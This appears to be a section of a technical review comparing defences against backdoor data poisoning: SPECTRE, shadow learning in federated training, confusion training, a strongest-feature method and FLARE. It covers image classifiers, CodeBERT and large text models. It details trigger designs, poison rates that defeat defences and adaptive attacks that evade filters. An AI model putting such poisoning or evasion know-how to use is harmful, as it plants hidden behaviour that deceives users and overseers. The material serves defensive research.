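The result applies to a very wide two-layer network trained on data that fall into tight clusters, where the trigger is too small to move an image from one cluster to another. If the poisoned share of the training data is at most 1/(4(L − 1)), where L is the number of classes, training for a set number of steps gives a network that classifies triggered inputs correctly with high probability. The limit is about 2.8% for 10 classes and 0.25% for 100.

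A CIFAR-10 attack with 500 images poisons 1% of the training set, which is already under the limit for ten classes. Such attacks succeed more than 90% of the time in ordinary training, so the result depends on stopping early. SPECTRE retrains for the full 200 passes, which the corollary does not cover.

### Federated learning and backdoor leakage

In each round of federated learning, the server picks some users, called clients, who train the current model on their own data and send back updates. Malicious clients can train on poisoned images. A filter that removes most of their updates still lets a few through, and over thousands of rounds the model learns the backdoor from those few. Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage. They ran rival defences, including SPECTRE, for 12,000 rounds on handwritten digits with 3% of clients malicious, and the attack eventually succeeded almost every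 time against each of them.

Their answer, shadow learning, uses two models:

1. The backbone model trains on every client's updates with no defence, so it learns the backdoor along with the main task.
2. Once the backbone's accuracy on the target class settles, each client sends the average representation of its images with that label. The server runs SPECTRE on these averages to learn a filter, and uses it to exclude suspicious clients in later rounds.
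3. The shadow model trains from scratch on the remaining clients. It stops when its accuracy on the target class levels off, and the server trains a new one if that class's data change.
4. At test time, the backbone classifies each input. If it chooses the target class, the shadow model makes the final decision.

A triggered input normally makes the backbone choose the target class, so the input goes on to the shadow model, which should not have learned the trigger.

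This setting suits SPECTRE in one respect. Averaging ten clean images cuts their standard deviation by a factor of about 3.2 and makes their distribution more nearly Gaussian. A malicious client's ten target-labelled images are all poisoned, so averaging does not shrink the shift, and the separation in clean standard deviations grows by the same factor. But each round has only 50 clients, while the theorem requires about 300,000 points for 32 dimensions and 15% malicious clients, ignoring logarithmic factors.

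### The experiments

Wang and colleagues compared shadow learning with eight other defences on EMNIST (handwritten characters, here the ten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The trigger was a black square of 5 by 5 pixels in one corner, and on EMNIST it was meant to make the model classify sevens as ones. Each malicious client held 10 poisoned images. In the main tests, the defender knew the target class and the exact share of malicious clients.

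The table gives attack success rates, first with 15% malicious clients and then with 45%. "SPECTRE alone" filters the clients' representations in every round and trains one model on the rest.

| Dataset | Best of the other seven rivals | SPECTRE alone | Shadow learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 98.7%, 98.8% | 99.0%, 100% | 0.7%, 5.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.4%, 88.9% | 75.8%, 90.9% | 1.4%, 18.7% |
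| CIFAR-100 | 81.1%, 82.5% | 79.8%, 84.7% | 7.7%, 22.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 63.6%, 62.8% | 55.2%, 68.3% | 7.2%, 15.2% |

On EMNIST with 35% malicious clients, the attack succeeded 3.1% of the time against shadow learning and at least 99% of the time against every rival defence. Accuracy on ordinary digits stayed above 99.5%.

The results depend on what clients are willing to send. When data differed between clients, as in the original EMNIST, averages over target-labelled images still kept the attack's success rate between 3.1% and 11.1%. When clients sent only an average over all their images, which reveals less, the rate was 57% to 74%.

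### How much of this is SPECTRE's doing?

SPECTRE alone fails in these tests, so the filter by itself does not explain the low attack success rates. When few clients are malicious, early stopping explains much of the result. With 3% malicious clients and no filter, the EMNIST model reached 99% accuracy on ordinary digits while the attack still succeeded at most 1% of the time.

With 25% malicious clients, the model instead learned the backdoor before the main task. If each malicious client held 10 poisoned images out of 100, 2.5% of all the images were poisoned, just under the corollary's limit for ten classes. The limit is therefore a poor guide to real networks.

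The filter matters at these higher shares of malicious clients. At 45%, early stopping gave a poor trade-off between accuracy and attack success, both alone and with RFA, a rival method that combines updates through a geometric median. Early stopping with SPECTRE did well even without the backbone, though not quite as well as the full system.

The backbone helps when the data change. In one test, the number of images of the digits two to five fell to a tenth. A shadow model used for every prediction did badly because it had seen too few of those digits. The full system kept 99.7% accuracy and limited the attack's success rate to 1.0%.

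These comparisons support filtering in general more than robust whitening. Wang and colleagues note that other filters, including spectral signatures, could replace SPECTRE in the system, but they did not test any of these against SPECTRE in that setting. Such a test would show whether the robust covariance estimate matters when the points are client averages.

Wang and colleagues did test an attacker who tries to shrink the separation by adding a term to the malicious clients' training objective that pulls the representations of poisoned images towards those of clean ones. On EMNIST, the attack never succeeded more than about 7% of the time, even with 45% malicious clients, compared with 5% without the extra term. This is encouraging, but they report only the success rate of the whole system, and early stopping may have blocked the backdoor even where the filter let malicious clients through.

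## How does SPECTRE compare with newer ways of finding poisoned examples?

Newer methods usually find more poison than SPECTRE in direct tests, but each has a drawback or a gap in its testing. Confusion training needs clean examples and about twice the computing time, and a method that searches for the strongest feature in the data requires training 100,000 networks. FLARE needs little computation and no clean data, but its developers tested it only with large amounts of poison and never against SPECTRE.

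All three drop or loosen SPECTRE's central assumption, that a normally trained network will separate poisoned images from clean ones at one particular layer.

### Confusion training

Qi and colleagues introduced confusion training in the ResNet-18 study, which compared it with SPECTRE and other defences. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, then keeps training it on pairs of batches. One batch comes from the suspect data, and the other, weighted 19 times as heavily, contains clean images with random wrong labels. The wrong labels break the link between the look of a truck and the label "truck", but the clean images contain no trigger, so the link between the trigger and the target class survives. The network then misclassifies most clean images but still gives poisoned ones the attacker's label. The defender deletes the images whose labels the network still predicts.

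The wrong labels change at every step, because otherwise the network could memorise them along with the whole training set. The defender runs six rounds, each with a newly trained network and a smaller set of suspect examples. The second round uses the half of the dataset that the network fits best, and the last uses a hundredth of the dataset, so the poison becomes more concentrated. A statistical test then picks the classes to clean. Unlike SPECTRE's rule, this test can pick several classes or none. The method also doesn't need an estimate of the amount of poison.

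Qi and colleagues tested confusion training on 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB. It detected at least 94.2% of the poison in every test, and no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time after retraining. In the four GTSRB attacks where SPECTRE found no poison, confusion training detected between 94.2% and 99.6% of it. Some of that gap probably comes from SPECTRE cleaning the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10 the practical difference was small, because both methods brought the success rates of all 11 attacks below 5%.

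Each method had some help in this comparison. SPECTRE received the true number of poisoned images, and confusion training received 2,000 clean images from CIFAR-10's own test set, which match the training data better than a defender's own photographs would. The clean images don't need labels in advance, because the network trained on the suspect data can label them.

With only 250 clean images, confusion training still stopped every CIFAR-10 attack. However, it deleted up to 21.4% of the clean data, and its detection rate for Adaptive-Patch fell to 84.3%. Accuracy after retraining stayed above 91%.

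The detection rate also fell below 90% in two further tests with 1% of the dataset poisoned, to 86.6% for an all-to-all attack and 83.6% for an attack that used image rotation as the trigger. Neither attack succeeded more than 7.2% of the time after retraining. The choice of network matters more. Confusion training was stable on ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 but often failed on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, which Qi and colleagues think are too hard to train for the method to work well.

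Confusion training also detected over 99% of the poison in the full 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, and deleted 0.1% of the clean images. The attacks poisoned 1% of the training set, or about 13,000 images, while an ImageNet class has only about 1,300 clean images. SPECTRE would probably fail in such a class, where most of the images are poisoned. Confusion training also detected at least 99.8% of the poison in a dataset of 600,000 Windows programs, used to train a network to tell malware from harmless software.

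On one graphics card, confusion training took 150 minutes on CIFAR-10 and 93 on GTSRB, compared with 77 and 41 for spectral signatures. Qi and colleagues did not time SPECTRE, but they expect it to take about as long as spectral signatures because training the network takes most of the time. SPECTRE's search over k adds some computation.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that no defence can detect backdoors without assuming something about the data or the attack, because a trigger can be an ordinary feature. They added computer-generated hats to ImageNet's cat photographs, and the trained network then tended to label other things wearing hats as cats. Some features work as triggers even when nobody has tampered with the training data. For example, adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier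 label it "tennis ball". The night-time deer photographs pose the same problem for SPECTRE.

Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the network's average margin on images that have a certain feature when k of the training images have it. The margin is the score for the labelled class minus the highest score for any other class. The feature's strength is then

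s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from adding one more example. A trigger must be strong for the backdoor to work with few examples. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the trigger, and a defence would have no reason to prefer removing the trigger.

Khaddaj and colleagues measured strength without knowing the trigger by training 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. They used these networks to estimate how much each training image raises the margin of every other image. A network learns the same trigger from every poisoned image, so these images raise one another's margins. The method searches for groups of images that raise one another's margins most, and deletes the 10% of images that appear in such groups most often.

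Khaddaj and colleagues prove that an exact search would return precisely the poisoned images if the trigger is the strongest feature by a wide enough margin and the estimates are accurate. An exact search is too slow, so they use an approximate one that the proof does not cover.

The comparison with SPECTRE used the code that SewoongLab published. The table shows the share of triggered test images that the retrained network classified correctly, so higher is better. The triggered images came from every class, including the target, so a perfect attack would leave this figure at about 10%.

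| Attack | Poison ratio | No defence | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, A | 1.5% | 19.9% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, A | 5% | 12.9% | 13.6% | no figure | 83.1% |
| Wrong labels, B | 1.5% | 49.6% | 78.2% | 45.3% | 84.1% |
| Wrong labels, B | 5% | 10.7% | 13.3% | no figure | 83.7% |
| Clean-label | 1.5% | 75.6% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 83.7% |
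| Clean-label | 5% | 41.9% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, unperturbed | 5% | 71.7% | 82.7% | 77.0% | 84.0% |
| Clean-label, unperturbed | 10% | 52.1% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 84.7% |

SPECTRE barely helped, and it did worse than spectral signatures in all six settings. Hayase and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both found the opposite on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most about 0.3 points after SPECTRE but by 1.1 to 1.4 points after spectral signatures, so spectral signatures may have cleaned every class while SPECTRE cleaned only one, possibly the wrong one. The network, a ResNet-9, also differed from those in the other studies. Whatever the cause, these results show that SPECTRE's published code can fail on simple attacks in someone else's set-up.

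The strongest-feature method isn't a practical replacement for SPECTRE because it used 100,000 networks and lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points. In the same comparison, an older method, inverse self-paced learning, did better in six of the eight settings. It assumes that poisoned examples don't help a network to classify clean ones.

The assumption about strength also failed in the second row of the table. Random halves of the dataset already held so much poison that adding more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on random 30% subsets instead. They found the problem by measuring the strength of a trigger they had planted, which a real defender couldn't do.

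### FLARE

*FLARE* (Hou, Luo and colleagues, 2024) combines all of a network's hidden layers because the layer that reveals the poison differs between attacks. In one all-to-all attack on CIFAR-10, poisoned and clean images were separated in the early and middle layers, but less so in the deeper ones. A defence that uses only a late layer could miss that poison. Hayase and colleagues suspected a similar problem when SPECTRE failed on some pairs of classes.

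FLARE records how unusual an image's most extreme activation is in every channel of every hidden layer. It joins these numbers into one representation, compresses it, and splits the whole dataset into two clusters. The last few layers separate the ordinary classes from one another, so FLARE drops them one at a time until most images form a single cluster. Poisoned images share a trigger and should form an especially tight cluster, so FLARE deletes whichever cluster stays intact over the wider range of density thresholds.

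This procedure doesn't need clean data, and it doesn't need to be told the number of poisoned examples or the target class. Hou and colleagues tested it on 22 attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the dataset poisoned. It detected at least 95.8% of the poisoned images in 21 of the attacks and 80.5% in the other, which warps images and gives them random labels. It never deleted more than 0.3% of the clean images. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 it deleted 0.01% of the data, or about five images. The clustering added 180 seconds to a training run of 1,365 seconds.

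Hou and colleagues cite SPECTRE but did not test it, and the two methods have been tested under mostly different conditions. FLARE's tests used poison rates from 2% to 10%, which is 1,000 to 5,000 images, whereas Hayase and colleagues planted at most 500 when testing SPECTRE. It is unknown whether FLARE could find 125 poisoned images. FLARE did detect 92.1% of the images poisoned by Adaptive-Patch, but that test used 5,000 poisoned images, and this attack is easier to detect when there are more of them.

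FLARE's perfect score on a clean-label attack is also weak evidence. The attack poisoned ten per cent of CIFAR-10's training set, which is 5,000 images, or the entire target class. The undefended network's accuracy was 84.2%, about ten points below normal, which is what you would expect if it could no longer recognise that class without the trigger.

The same tests include confusion training, but the results differ greatly from those of Qi and colleagues. Confusion training detected none of the poison in the clean-label attack and less than 16% in every all-to-all or random-label attack. It probably missed all the clean-label poison because it picks classes by comparing the images that the network still fits with those it doesn't, and a class made up entirely of poison leaves nothing to compare.

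The all-to-all results are harder to reconcile with the 86.6% that Qi and colleagues reported. Hou and colleagues used ten times as much poison, which may be part of the reason. One of their results for confusion training also looks like a copying error, because its detection and false positive rates are identical to those given for another method on the same attack.

FLARE is also sensitive to one of its settings. When Hou and colleagues raised its threshold for a stable cluster from 0.02 to 0.05, it deleted 34% of the clean images under one attack and 41% under another.

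### Do results on small datasets carry over?

Many backdoor defences that do well on the handwritten digits of MNIST fail on ImageNet, according to *SoK*, a study by Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) of how researchers evaluate these defences. They reviewed 183 papers from leading security and AI conferences. About 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10 and only about 20% used ImageNet, while 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, some defences did not finish within ten hours, and only Meta-Sift kept both high accuracy and an attack success rate near zero. Meta-Sift extracts a clean subset from a poisoned dataset, so it might also supply the clean images that confusion training needs.

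They did not test SPECTRE, confusion training, FLARE or the strongest-feature method, but they did test spectral signatures, SPECTRE's closest relative. On CIFAR-100, attacks still succeeded 41% of the time on average after this defence when 0.5% of the dataset was poisoned, and 95% of the time when 20% was poisoned. CIFAR-100 has only 500 images per class, so in attacks that relabel images, poison makes up about a third of the target class at the lowest rate and 95% at the highest. These results are therefore poor evidence about the small attacks SPECTRE was designed to catch.

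The wider warning does apply to SPECTRE, because most of its tests used CIFAR-10 and those on full-size photographs used only two or ten classes. Abad and colleagues also repeated one attack ten times and found that the success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences, which is a reason for caution about the single runs in the SPECTRE paper.

### Language and code models

The SPECTRE results described so far all come from images. Researchers have used the spectral signature method on models that process computer code, and Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, studied how best to configure it. They trained CodeBERT to write short descriptions of code and poisoned its training data with triggers made of code that did not change what a program does. With 1% of the data poisoned and no defence, every attack succeeded 100%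 of the time.

Earlier work on code usually scored examples along the ten directions of greatest variance. Le and colleagues tested 28 combinations of settings, using between one and 50 directions, two models for producing the representations, and two deletion rates. In two-thirds of the attack scenarios, the best settings differed from the usual ones and lowered the attack success rate by a further 42 points on average. For one trigger at a 5% poisoning rate, attacks succeeded 100% of the time with the usual settings and 4.3% of the time with better ones.

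They also found that the share of poison removed was only weakly related to the attack success rate after retraining. Comparisons that report only detection rates, including some of those above, may therefore rank defences wrongly.

None of the 28 combinations whitens the representations, so the study does not show whether SPECTRE would work on code. Dong and colleagues tried the QUE score on word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, but without SPECTRE's robust whitening.

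A model that writes text has no classes, so SPECTRE would have to search the whole dataset at once. Its estimator would have far more examples, but the poison would be a smaller share of them. If that share were as small as the 0.00016% of training text that was poisoned for Souly and colleagues' largest model, the poison would have to sit about 600 clean standard deviations away, instead of five, to add as much variance as it does in the two-axis example. SPECTRE would probably need to divide the data into much smaller groups first.

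The table compares the four methods. With any of them, the defender still has to train the final network on the cleaned data.

| Method | Clean data needed | Must the defender know the poison rate? | Cost before the final training | Known failures and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | None | Yes, at least roughly | One training run, plus the search over k | Some adaptive attacks; choosing the wrong class; classes that are mostly poison; all-to-all attacks |
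| Confusion training | About 2,000 examples; 250 with more false positives | No | About two training runs | Unstable on VGG-16 and DenseNet-121; conflicting results on all-to-all attacks |
| Strongest feature | None | Roughly, to decide how many examples to delete | 100,000 small networks | Misses the trigger if the random subsets hold too much poison |
| FLARE | None | No | One training run, plus about 13% | Sensitive to its stability threshold; no tests below 2% poison |
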